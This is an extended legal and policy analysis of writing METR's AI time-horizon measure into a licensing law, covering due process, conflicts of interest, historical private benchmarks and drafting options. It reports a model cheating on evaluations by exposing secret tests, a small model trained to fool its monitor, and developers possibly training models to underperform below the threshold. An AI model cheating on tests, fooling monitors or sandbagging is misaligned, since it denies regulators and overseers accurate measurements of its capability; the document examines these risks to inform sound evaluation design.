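Examiners who set licensing tests for doctors and lawyers face the same conflict, and they publish the subjects and some old questions but keep current questions secret. Courts have accepted this practice. In *Tyler v. Vickery* (1975), applicants who had failed Georgia's bar examination wanted a review of their results, and the Fifth Circuit held that the right to retake the examination was sufficient protection.

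A right to be tested again would suit AI less well because, as the re-measurement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested, a result can change a lot by chance. If a model's long-run average were exactly at the three-hour limit, each test would have about an even chance of coming out below it. A developer allowed three independent tests, with the lowest result counting, would avoid needing a licence about seven times out of eight. The law would have to require averaging the results instead of letting the developer choose one.

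A static reference also makes it harder to release old tasks. Once METR stopped using the TH1.1 tasks, it could publish them so that the public could see how the test had worked. But if a statute still required TH1.1, publishing the tasks would ruin the test, and METR would have to keep them secret until the law changed. A dynamic reference allows METR to retire tasks and then publish them.

A better approach is to let an independent expert see the tasks but not pass them on. In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), a union demanded the questions from an aptitude test after power company employees it represented had failed to qualify for promotion. The company offered to show the questions to a psychologist of the union's choice, and the Supreme Court held that it did not have to give them directly to the union. The case applied labour law and not the Constitution, but the same compromise could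 easily be used here. A developer could choose a qualified reviewer from outside the AI companies to examine the disputed tasks under a duty of confidentiality.

Such reviews can find mistakes. New Jersey's Supreme Court let experts examine the source code of the state's breath-testing machine before it decided *State v. Chun* (2008). The experts found an error that could affect readings when a driver had to give a third breath sample. The court approved the machine but ordered a correction. The case is a useful precedent for METR's suite, which could also be accurate enough to use and still contain faults that only a hostile reader would look for.

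### Disputes about one model and disputes about the scale

A right to be heard usually applies to decisions about particular people, not to general rules. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in two cases about property in Denver. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), it held that owners whom the city had charged individually for paving their street were entitled to a hearing on the amounts. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), it held that owners had no right to a hearing when officials raised the valuation of all property in the city by 40%.

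METR makes both kinds of decision. It judges one model when it counts a suspicious GPT-5 run as a failure, and it alters the scale for every model, much as the Colorado officials did, when it adds tasks or changes the curve. A developer would have a good claim to an individual hearing on its own runs. If METR changed the scale, the developer could expect only a general chance to comment, and only if the law provided one.

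Some objections begin as an argument about one model and end by changing the others.

| Objection | What the developer would need to see | Whose figures change if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| METR scored a run wrongly | The record of the run, and the task | That model only |
| The scaffold or token budget was unsuitable | METR's trials on its practice tasks | That model only |
| A task is faulty | The task and its scoring code | Every model tested on it |
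| The human time for a task is wrong | Records of the human attempts | Every model tested on it |
| The curve is wrong | Raw results and code, which METR publishes | Every model |

The times humans take to complete the tasks would be the hardest part of the measurement to contest, because a developer preparing for a hearing would need the unpublished records that ErnestScribbler had to ask METR for.

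Houston's schools used a private company's software to rate teachers and decide whom to dismiss. The company kept its formulas secret, and correcting one teacher's score could have changed everyone else's. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers take their due-process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores, and the parties later settled. METR is much more open than that company, but correcting one developer's score could also change the scores of others. If OpenAI proved that a task was broken, removing it might raise the score of a competitor's model above three hours, even though the competitor took no part in the dispute.

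### How much process a developer is due

The general due process test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in keeping them, the risk of a mistake and the likely value of more safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. It decided that a hearing after the benefits stopped was enough, partly because the decision to stop them relied on medical reports, which are easier to assess on paper than a witness's honesty.

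Delaying a product's release can cost a developer a lot of money, but no company depends on that money the way a disabled person depends on a monthly payment. The government's interest is stronger than it was in Eldridge's case, because a dangerous model can do harm before a hearing ends. The parties would mostly argue about the risk of a mistake.

That risk is considerable near the limit. The rough calculation from GPT-5's interval gave a 32% chance that the model's true time horizon was under three hours when METR measured it at 214 minutes. But most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of suitable tasks, which a hearing can't fix. A hearing helps with errors of judgement, and at METR those mostly concern how it treats cheating.

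Several reviewers decide how to score suspicious runs, but METR describes no step at which the developer can see those decisions and reply. The decisions have little effect on the results for some models, but METR wrote in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (June 2026) that the result for this OpenAI model depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested on one of its standard scaffolds. In one case it hid code in its draft answers to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

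A small calculation with the invented agent used to explain the formula shows how much such decisions can matter. With *a* = 4.5 and *b* = 0.6, its horizon is 181 minutes, and it succeeds in half its runs on tasks of that length. If reviewers change one success in ten to a failure, the rate there falls to 45% and the log-odds drop from 0 to about −0.2. Assuming for simplicity the same drop at every task length, *a* becomes 4.3 and

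log₂(*h*) = 4.3 / 0.6 ≈ 7.17

which gives a horizon of about 144 minutes. The agent no longer needs a licence.

Counting cheating as failure lowers the horizon, so under the example clause a developer would gain by arguing that its own model had cheated. Most people would worry more about a model that breaks into its test environment than about one that cheats less, yet only the second would need a licence. METR points out that cheating rates also depend partly on the prompts in the scaffold, so a developer could dispute METR's wording too. A legislature should decide in advance how such runs count, and preferably make frequent cheating a separate reason for review.

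Because the government needs to act quickly, it could probably hold the hearing after the decision, if the hearing came soon. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended Barchi, a horse trainer, for 15 days after a drug test on a horse. The Supreme Court allowed the state to rely on the laboratory's result and suspend him before a hearing, but found the procedure unconstitutional because it did not assure him a prompt hearing before the suspension ended. An agency could similarly use METR's figure to block a model's release, provided that it gave the developer the disputed runs immediately and decided the appeal within weeks.

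### Waiting for a figure

The time METR takes to measure a model makes even the initial decision difficult. The thousand or so runs should in theory take a day, but a measurement takes at least a week or two, partly because the testing software breaks or tasks need repair. For some models, the gap between the release date and the date on METR's results page is longer.

| Model | Release | Added by METR | Days between |
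|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |

METR was replacing its suite for part of this time, which may explain the longest waits. It can be much faster with early access, and it listed GPT-5 within a day of release. But early access depends on an agreement with the developer. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary. That may be acceptable for voluntary research, but in a licensing system it would let a company delay the document that determines its own legal status.

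The absence of a figure is also hard to appeal. METR doesn't promise to measure every model. It gives priority to evaluations that inform judgements about the risks of autonomous AI, but also tests some models out of curiosity. If METR measured one company's model and skipped a rival's, the clause as applied to published figures would burden only the first company. A court would probably not find this irrational enough to be unconstitutional, since governments may deal with a problem in stages. The first company would still have a fair complaint, and the obvious remedy is to require someone to measure, by a deadline, every model that plausibly comes near the limit.

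### Whether METR can act as judge

Due process also forbids decision-makers with a stake in the outcome. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the mayor who tried the case kept part of the costs charged to people he convicted. Payment alone does not disqualify a decision-maker. *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982) upheld a system in which private insurance companies appointed the officers who decided disputed Medicare claims, because the government paid the claims and the insurers gained nothing by refusing them.

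If the government paid METR the same fee for every measurement, METR would resemble those insurers more than the mayor, though other financial ties between METR and the companies it tests could change that. A fee paid only when a model crossed the limit would be indefensible. It would also be hard to defend letting METR hear appeals against its own scores. *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) allows one body to investigate and decide a case, so this arrangement would not automatically be unlawful, but a separate reviewer would cost little compared with the tests.

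The reviewer would need a standard for statistical disputes, and pension law has one. When an employer leaves a shared pension plan, it may owe a large sum that the plan's actuary calculates. In *Concrete Pipe v. Construction Laborers Pension Trust* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a presumption that the calculation is right. To overcome it, an employer must show that no reasonable actuary would have accepted the combination of methods and assumptions.

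Applying the same rule to time horizons would settle most arguments in METR's favour. Under an eight-hour limit, Anthropic could cite the reanalyses that put Claude Opus 4.6 below that limit. It could also cite METR's finding that capping human times at eight hours shortens horizons by 10 to 15%, and point out that Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. Anthropic would still lose, because a reasonable statistician could have made METR's choice. The Court could be confident in actuaries partly because they have professional standards. Time horizons have existed only since March 2025 and have no comparable standards, so a reviewer would have little except METR's own practice for judging what is reasonable.

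## What happened to other private measures that the law came to depend on

Time horizons are too new for anyone to know how they would work after decades of legal use, but some older private measures have been used in law that long. Credit ratings, the LIBOR interest rate, the US Pharmacopeia and the ASHRAE 90.1 standard for energy use in buildings each illustrate a different risk or remedy. Their histories can show how a problem develops and how long governments take to repair it, but not how often such references go wrong. The four are not a random sample, and the two financial measures are famous because they failed. Most of the thousands of standards that Bremer counted in federal regulations never make the news.

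### Credit ratings and the value of legal status

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote ratings into its rule on how much capital securities brokers must hold. A broker needed less capital for a bond if at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" rated it in one of their top four categories. The rule did not define the phrase, so SEC staff decided by letter which agencies qualified. Other financial regulators later adopted the term.

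The SEC chose the threshold, and credit rating agencies decided which bonds met it, using methods they could change at any time. A law that names METR's published figure would create a similar arrangement.

Legal status also changed what the agencies were selling. They had once sold their reports to investors, but around 1970 they began charging bond issuers. After 1975, an issuer that paid for a good rating was also buying easier access to regulated investors. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy calls this a "regulatory license" and argues that agencies could keep selling it even when their ratings were poor. Competitors needed SEC recognition to sell the same access, and only three agencies had it at the end of 2002.

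The system failed most badly with mortgages. Banks pooled home loans and divided the income into layers, some of which were paid before others. Because the agencies had made their rating models available, a bank could adjust the layers until as much of the pool as possible qualified for the top rating, AAA. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave that rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. The agencies later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities rated AAA that year.

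The law was only one cause of this. The rating agencies also had too little data on nationwide falls in house prices, and issuers could choose whichever agency gave the highest ratings. Later events suggest that the legal references explain only part of investors' reliance on ratings. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required every federal agency to remove ratings from its regulations and substitute its own standard of creditworthiness, yet the three largest rating agencies still issue well over 90% of ratings.

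Removing the references to credit ratings was also slow. The SEC changed its 1975 capital rule only in December 2013, and did not remove ratings from Regulation M, which restricts trading during securities offerings, until June 2023. A legislature that adopted METR's figure in a single phrase could likewise need years to remove it, especially if other regulators had copied the phrase.

### LIBOR and the end of a benchmark

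LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from each other. The British Bankers' Association, a trade group, published it from 1986. For most of the 2000s, each of 16 banks reported every morning the rate at which it thought it could borrow dollars. LIBOR was the average of the eight answers left after removing the four highest and four lowest.

Dropping the extremes makes manipulation harder but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a bank's honest answer is 5.30%, which falls in the middle eight, and the highest of the four discarded low answers is 5.26%. If the bank states 5.20% instead, its answer drops out and 5.26% takes its place in the average. The average falls by 0.04 / 8 = 0.005 percentage points. On a three-month position of $10 billion, that is worth about $125,000.

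Traders at several banks asked the colleagues who submitted the rates for changes of this kind. During the financial crisis, some banks also understated their borrowing costs to look healthier. Barclays paid American and British authorities about $450 million in June 2012, and the fines for all banks eventually totaled about $9 billion.

Britain then put LIBOR under official supervision and replaced the trade group with a new administrator. That dealt with the dishonesty, but banks had largely stopped borrowing from each other in the way LIBOR described. In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, then head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, said that banks had made only 15 relevant transactions in 2016 for one version of the rate. He announced that the authority would not make banks keep submitting rates after 2021. The main dollar versions lasted until 30 June 2023.

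By then, dollar contracts worth more than $200 trillion had used LIBOR, and many of the older ones had no workable rule for replacing it. Congress supplied one in the LIBOR Act of 2022, which replaced LIBOR in those contracts with a rate based on SOFR. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates SOFR from actual overnight loans. SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR, so the act adds a fixed amount that depends on the length of the loan period. For three-month LIBOR, the amount is 0.26161 percentage points, the median difference between the two rates over five years. The act also replaced LIBOR in a federal statute on payments to student-loan lenders.

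The repair worked smoothly, but the conditions were good. Bailey had given nearly six years' notice, the replacement already existed, and economists had years of data on both rates.

### The US Pharmacopeia, a dynamic reference since 1906

The United States Pharmacopeia is a book of standards for the strength, quality and purity of drugs. Doctors first published it in 1820, and a private nonprofit still revises it. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 made it a crime to sell a drug under a name listed in the book if the drug fell short of the standard the book set at the time of the investigation. The 1938 act that replaced it, which is still in force, covers the book and "any supplement" to it. Each revision therefore changes federal law automatically, and a first violation can bring up to a year in prison. It is unusual for a national pharmacopeia to be private. In a 1926 survey of 23 national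 pharmacopeias, only those of the United States and Venezuela were.

The advantage of such a reference became clear in 2008, when a contaminant in the blood thinner heparin passed the book's existing tests. Within months, at the request of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the publisher added tests that could detect it, and these became binding without an act of Congress or a new regulation.

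The constitutional objection is that Congress let a private body define a crime. The act doesn't specify how strict the publisher's standards must be, and the FDA cannot veto a new standard of strength or purity. The act also defines "drug" to include anything listed in the book, so on a literal reading the publisher can expand the FDA's jurisdiction by adding an entry.

The main defence relies on an exception that lets a manufacturer depart from the book's standard if the label plainly states the difference. James Beal, who chaired the publisher's board of trustees, argued in 1935 that manufacturers' legal duties therefore stay the same however often the book changes. But a manufacturer whose product no longer meets a revised standard must still change the product or the label. Walton Wheeler, general counsel of the drug company Eli Lilly, argued in 1946 that the law only requires honest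 labelling, since anyone who sells "sulfur" is claiming that it meets the book's standard for sulfur. Thomas Christopher replied in 1951 that the name implies this only because the law made the book's definition binding.

Another defence is that Congress can't write hundreds of drug standards and keep them current. In 1911, a federal court accepted that the meaning of "adulterated" could change over time. The judge relied on a Supreme Court decision that let the Secretary of War identify bridges that obstructed ships. But the secretary was a public official, and Congress had told him what to look for.

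The reference has lasted partly because courts have avoided ruling on whether it is valid. In 1896 Ohio's Supreme Court read a similar state law as adopting only the edition that existed when the law passed, so a seller of the red dye cochineal did not have to meet a later standard. The federal act cannot be read that way, because it also covers "any supplement" to the book. In 1975 a federal judge in New Jersey instead held that a listing in the book was only evidence that a home pregnancy test was a drug, and that the manufacturer could rebut it.

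Barry Cadden raised the objection again after contaminated steroid injections from his company killed more than 60 people and made about 700 others ill. In 2016 the judge agreed that prosecutors could not tell the jury that the book's standards had the force of law. But he let them argue that Cadden committed fraud by misrepresenting the company's compliance with the standards. The jury convicted Cadden of racketeering and fraud in 2017.

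The Pharmacopeia therefore supports the dynamic form of the example clause less strongly than its age suggests. It shows that such a reference can work for more than a century, but not that a court would enforce it if a defendant challenged it directly. A drug maker can also comply with a revision by changing a label, which a developer can't do when a revision moves its model's result from 170 minutes to 190.

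### ASHRAE 90.1 and the official determination

ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers, publishes Standard 90.1, which sets minimum energy efficiency for commercial buildings. Under the Energy Policy Act of 1992, a new edition has no federal legal effect until the Department of Energy decides that it would improve efficiency. The department has 12 months to decide. If it finds that the edition would improve efficiency, each state has two years to certify that its commercial building code is at least as strict as the new edition. Otherwise, the last approved edition remains the benchmark.

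The department compares the two editions by simulating standard building types under each, much as METR ran the same models on its old and new suites. It estimated that buildings meeting the 2022 edition would use 9.8% less energy on site than those meeting the 2019 edition.

The department approved all seven editions from 2004 to 2022. That could mean the editions were good or that the review was a formality. But after the Supreme Court's 2025 decision on the telephone fund, an agency's approval probably counts in a private delegation case even if the agency always gives it.

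The procedure has been slow. The department approved the 2004 edition only in December 2008. ASHRAE published the 2022 edition in January 2023 and the department approved it in March 2024, which was faster but still missed the deadline. Buildings last for decades and editions appear every three years, so a delay of 14 months does limited harm. METR changes its method much faster. If an agency had taken 14 months to consider TH1.1, it would not have finished when TH2 appeared in November 2026. By then METR had already stopped trusting TH1.1 for the strongest models.

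An AI agency would also face a harder question than the Department of Energy, which asks whether a new edition saves energy and can calculate the answer. The AI agency would have to judge whether a new suite measures dangerous capability better than the old one, without an independent measurement to compare them with. A change that makes the three-hour limit stricter isn't necessarily an improvement.

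### METR's funding and its dependence on access

METR differs from the authors of the older measures in how it earns its money, but like most of them it could stop publishing.

| Measure | Author's main income | Could a new figure or edition take effect without a public decision? | Could an official make the author continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | Fees from bond issuers | Yes | No |
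| LIBOR | Fees and bank membership | Yes | Yes, for a limited time, once Britain regulated it |
| US Pharmacopeia | Sales, mainly of reference samples for testing drugs | Yes | No |
| ASHRAE 90.1 | Membership, publications and events | No | No |
| Time horizon under the dynamic clause | Donations | Yes | No |

METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies (Curi, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026). That removes the rating agencies' worst incentive, since a developer can't reward METR with more business for a convenient figure. METR depends on donors instead, and in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) it asked for about $5 million for each of its three main workstreams in 2026. Donors have less reason than bond issuers to care about a particular result, but they may have views on AI policy, and they can stop giving.

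A bigger weakness is that METR needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release, and needs it even more to assess a whole company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR thanked them for allowing more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluators had received. A company that dislikes the result could decline to take part next time.

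### METR staff inside Anthropic

METR's relationship with Anthropic became much closer in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on equipment the company supplies. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part, but it is harder to call the team operationally independent when it needs Anthropic's computers and permission to do its work.

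Before Anthropic's chief executive proposed the idea in September, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not one, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also thinks METR might have to withdraw under the standard applied to accountants, who would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people under audit. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

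Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies, and that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at the leading developers are well suited to testing their models. Both points are fair. The ties would matter little when METR runs fixed tasks that an automatic scorer marks, but more when its staff decide whether a suspicious run was cheating or which tasks to add. Those decisions can move a model across the three-hour limit.

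METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, shows what a developer can withhold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, so readers at least know that some evidence is missing.

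Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had written *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* two weeks earlier, under formal terms that look worse. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it made no redactions. The outcomes probably differed because the October review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team also had access to internal data and staff, and more access gives an evaluator more evidence that it can't publish.

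Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives further details of that assessment. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

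None of this shows that Anthropic changed METR's conclusions, and METR disclosed most of it without being legally required to. The assessment also wasn't a time horizon measurement, for which METR normally publishes raw results. But if a licence depended on a figure measured before release, a developer could have commercial reasons to ask METR to keep those results confidential too, and then rivals and the public couldn't check them.

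### How developers might respond to a legal limit

Under the example clause, a developer would want a short time horizon, and an attempt to get one might not be obvious. In the invented example used to explain METR's formula, changing one in ten of the agent's successes to a failure shortened its horizon by about a fifth. The same reduction would bring a model from 225 minutes to 179, just under the limit. METR would struggle to spot the extra failures from the results, because models such as GPT-5 succeed on some runs of a task and fail on others even without deliberate underperformance.

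A developer could train a model to fail in this way. Volkswagen did something similar with cars, installing software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. It had sold about 11 million such cars by the time regulators exposed the practice in 2015. In a related case, METR reported that a small language model could learn to fool a much larger one that was monitoring it, after researchers trained it directly against that monitor. Most of METR's tasks are secret, which would make this kind of training harder but not impossible.

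Some of the gaming would be legal. Banks could redesign the layers of a mortgage pool to suit the rating agencies' model without lying about the pool. An AI developer could stop improving a model at 170 minutes, or submit it with a plain scaffold and sell better tools for it a month later. METR would have measured the submitted version correctly, but customers would be using a more capable system than the one the agency had exempted. Developers might also split a large project into several models that are each weak at the kinds of tasks METR uses, although with general-purpose models this would probably lose them too many sales.

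Statistics alone rarely prove deliberate manipulation. Investigators built the LIBOR cases largely on messages in which traders asked for particular rates, and they had the legal power to demand those messages. METR has no such power, and in 2025, after reviewing an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, it said that its practices at the time would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. The best argument for placing evaluators inside companies, despite doubts about their independence, is that someone with access to training records is much more likely to discover that a developer taught its model to fail.

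### Whether METR could still correct its mistakes

METR announced its correction of March 2026 openly, which cost it some embarrassment and little else.

In early 2007 a Moody's analyst discovered a coding error that had inflated the company's model ratings for a complex type of debt by one and a half to three and a half steps on the rating scale. An SEC investigation later found that the rating committee voted not to lower the ratings, partly because members worried about the company's reputation. The SEC brought no case over the decision, mainly because it doubted that it had jurisdiction over a committee that had met in Europe.

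METR has no customers to protect, so it would have less reason to hide an error. But a licensing law would give it new reasons to hesitate before correcting one. If a correction lowered a model's result from 185 minutes to 170, below the licensing threshold, the developer could object that it had paid for a licence it didn't need, and competitors that had delayed their own releases might ask for compensation. If a correction raised a model's result above the threshold, the developer would have an unlicensed product on the market and a motive to sue. A small nonprofit might respond by correcting its figures less often, or by having lawyers approve each correction first.

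Higher stakes could also improve METR's work. A government that relied on METR's figures would have good reason to pay for an outside check of the software before each release. Such a check might have caught the mistake in the curve earlier. With these checks, METR could issue fewer corrections, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was making fewer errors or was reluctant to admit them.

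### If METR stopped publishing

METR has no duty to keep measuring time horizons, and it wrote only that it "tentatively" planned to repeat its early-2026 risk assessment later in the year. It could drop the time horizon because donors lost interest or because it had found a better measure. It might also not want a role in the law. In July 2010, the credit rating agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings in the documents that accompany new securities, because the Dodd-Frank Act had just exposed them to greater liability for ratings quoted there. SEC rules required ratings in the documents for some bonds backed by loans, so sales of those bonds stalled until the SEC's staff told Ford's finance company that it could leave the ratings out.

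The dynamic clause would fail in a similar way. Models that METR had already measured would keep their last figures, but new models, which a legislature cares about most, would have none. The static clause would be no safer, because nobody outside METR has the complete set of tasks. No American agency can require METR to keep publishing for a while. A British regulator had that power over LIBOR's administrator and used it to keep a substitute version of some dollar rates going until September 2024.

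The 1938 drug law contains a more modest safeguard. If the FDA finds that the Pharmacopeia's method of testing a drug is inadequate, it must tell the publisher, and if the publisher doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the FDA can set a method itself. An AI agency could hold the same power, but before METR stopped measuring, the agency would need its own tasks and data on how long humans take to complete them. It would also need results from models tested under both systems, just as Congress had years of data on both LIBOR and SOFR. Developers withdraw old models within a few years, so an agency that waited until METR had stopped might find few left to test.

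## Ways to draft the reference, compared on one example

So far the example clause has had two forms, one that fixes METR's method at a date and one that follows every revision. A drafter could also make a fixed reference expire, let a revision bind only after an agency adopts it, or define the capability in words and treat METR's figure as evidence. To compare the five on equal terms, suppose a legislature had passed each of them on 1 December 2025, when TH1 was METR's only suite and put GPT-5 at 138 minutes. Each version requires a licence for any model that a developer offers to customers, including one already on sale, if it meets this condition:

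1. Static reference: its 50% time horizon is three hours or more under the method METR published in March 2025.
2. Static reference with an expiry date: the same, but the reference to METR's method lapses on 1 December 2026.
3. Dynamic reference: its 50% time horizon is three hours or more under METR's method, as METR may revise it from time to time.
4. Agency adoption: its 50% time horizon is three hours or more under METR's method of March 2025, or under a later version that the licensing agency has adopted.
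5. Definition in words: it can complete, at least half the time, software tasks that take a skilled professional new to the project three hours. A METR figure of three hours or more counts as proof unless the developer shows otherwise.

The table gives the result of four events under each version. Three happened in 2026, and the fourth, METR ceasing to publish, is hypothetical. The 16-hour ceiling can't affect a three-hour limit, so its column assumes a 20-hour limit.

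| Version | January revision puts GPT-5 at 214 minutes | March correction of the curve | Figures above 16 hours become unreliable | METR stops publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | GPT-5 stays exempt | The mistake stays in the law | Nobody can apply the limit until the legislature amends it | New models have no figure |
| Static with expiry | GPT-5 stays exempt until at least December | The mistake stays until at least December | The legislature must face the problem in December | The legislature must face the problem in December |
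| Dynamic | GPT-5 needs a licence the same day | Applies the same day | Nobody can apply the limit until METR has longer tasks | New models have no figure |
| Agency adoption | GPT-5 stays exempt until the agency adopts TH1.1 | Applies when the agency agrees | As for the dynamic version, plus the agency's review | The agency needs power to choose another measure |
| Definition in words | The agency hears arguments about both figures | The evidence changes but the definition doesn't | The agency relies on other evidence | The agency relies on other evidence |

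### The two static versions

Under the plain static version, the legislature decides everything once, and METR can't change the rule. This is the safest option constitutionally. Bremer quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Siegel's view that "static incorporation will always be constitutional", because the lawmaker has adopted a text that already exists.

This version would have caused a problem within two weeks. METR has TH1 figures only for models up to November 2025. It measured GPT-5.2, which came out on 11 December, on TH1.1, so that model has no figure under the method specified in the law. Somebody else would have had to run TH1 on it, even after METR had removed or changed 68 of TH1's 170 tasks.

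An expiry date makes the legislature reconsider the method, and since the legislature chooses each edition itself, METR still gets no power over the law. The drafter has to decide how long the reference should last and what happens if nobody renews it. At the growth rate METR measured on TH1.1, time horizons grow about sevenfold in a year, so even a one-year reference will come to cover a very different group of models from the one the legislature had in mind. A shorter period would suit the technology better, but few legislatures could renew the reference that often.

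If the whole licence requirement lapses with the reference, a developer that dislikes licensing only has to delay the renewal. Pennsylvania took 16 months to restore its impairment ratings after the court struck them down, which suggests that the delay could be long. A better default is to let only the reference lapse and replace it with a cruder trigger, such as the federal bills' threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. A company with a large but weak model would then have a reason to lobby for renewal.

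The reference can also lapse just after a new suite is released. METR's TH2 appeared on 20 November 2026, 11 days before this reference would have lapsed. The legislature would have had to choose between a suite it knew was nearly saturated and one it had barely had time to examine.

### The dynamic version

Under the dynamic version, METR decides, and the law usually adapts within hours of METR publishing. But METR needs time to build a new suite. It warned on 8 May 2026 that figures above 16 hours were unreliable, and Kinniment and colleagues published the longer tasks 196 days later. A 20-hour limit would have been unusable throughout that period, even with the most flexible reference available.

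This version is open to both of the main constitutional objections, private delegation and lack of fair notice. A waiting period deals with the notice objection. If the clause made a revision take effect 90 days after METR published it, OpenAI would have had until late April to apply for a licence for GPT-5. The waiting period does not resolve the delegation objection, because METR's decision would still bind everyone once the period ended.

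### Adoption by an agency

Requiring an agency's agreement answers the delegation objection, as long as the agency can reject a revision on policy grounds. Congress can require the agency to adopt each revision before it binds anyone, as in the fourth version above, or let each revision take effect unless the agency rejects it by a deadline.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission used the second procedure this year for toddler beds, under a statute on infant products that works like the one for toys. The standards body ASTM notified the commission of a revised standard on 2 March (Federal Register, 2026). The commission asked for comments nine days later and received six, all from individuals. It then chose not to reject the revision, which was due to bind manufacturers from 29 August, 180 days after ASTM's notice.

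The commission could have rejected the changes because it concluded that none of them affected safety, but it let them take effect. That did no harm, since they were only a few clarifications about mattress sizes. An AI statute copied from this one could let a change of tasks take effect just as easily, even though the new tasks might bring several more models under the law. The procedure also doesn't keep the law up to date, since ASTM had revised the toddler-bed standard ten times since 2011 and only three of those revisions had become binding.

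Using both procedures would be sensible. Corrections of acknowledged mistakes could take effect unless the agency objects, since few people would want to keep the mistake. A change of tasks should take effect only if the agency approves it. Before deciding, the agency could ask METR to retest models close to the limit. Bremer found that agencies sometimes ask a standards body to look into a new problem and update its standard, so this request would not be unusual.

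The infant-product statute has two other features worth copying. According to the text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, the commission may postpone a revision beyond the 180 days. It may also make the binding standard stricter than ASTM's, as it did with its first toddler-bed rule in 2011. An AI agency should have a broader form of the second power, so that it can raise or lower the three-hour limit when it adopts a new suite.

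The drawbacks are delay, as with the toy and building-energy standards, and more lawsuits. Developers could challenge the agency's reasons in court each time, which they can't do with METR's.

### A definition in words

Under the fifth version, the agency decides whether each model is covered, using METR's findings as evidence. This avoids private delegation almost entirely, because the legislature has stated the legal test in its own words and METR's revisions change only the evidence. It also works if METR closes. It is the only one of the five versions that can deal directly with a developer who has trained a model to do badly on METR's tests, provided the statute lets the agency prove that a model is covered despite a low METR figure.

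Its weakness is that the wording doesn't identify the tasks. Even "software tasks" is too loose. SWE-Lancer is a set of freelance programming jobs, each with the price a client paid, and METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a decent guide to the hours an engineer needs, so longer jobs in this set may be no harder for an AI. If so, a time horizon measured on them would mean very little, yet the jobs plainly fit the statutory definition. A developer could therefore argue that the definition is too vague for it to know whether it needs a licence. The agency could help by ruling in advance, but it would need its own tasks, or METR's, to do so.

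The burden of proof would also decide many cases. In January, OpenAI could have disputed the new figure of 214 minutes by citing the old one of 138. Neither side could have proved its figure right, so OpenAI would probably have lost if it had to disprove the new figure and won if the agency had to prove it. The legislature should assign the burden deliberately, because the choice affects how strict the law is near the limit, much as choosing one end of a confidence interval does.

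This version never goes out of date, but each decision near the limit could take months. It suits a regulator with its own testing staff and few models to judge.

### Converting the three-hour limit

Every version that can move to a new suite has to deal with the change of scale. The simplest answer is to move the limit along with the figures. Five of the recent models that METR measured on both suites can supply the factor: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4, o3 and GPT-5. Dividing each model's TH1.1 figure by its TH1 figure and taking the geometric mean gives

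(1.07 × 1.11 × 1.17 × 1.29 × 1.55)^(1/5) ≈ 1.23

so 180 minutes on TH1 corresponds to about 221 minutes on TH1.1. GPT-5, at 214, is below the limit again and needs no licence.

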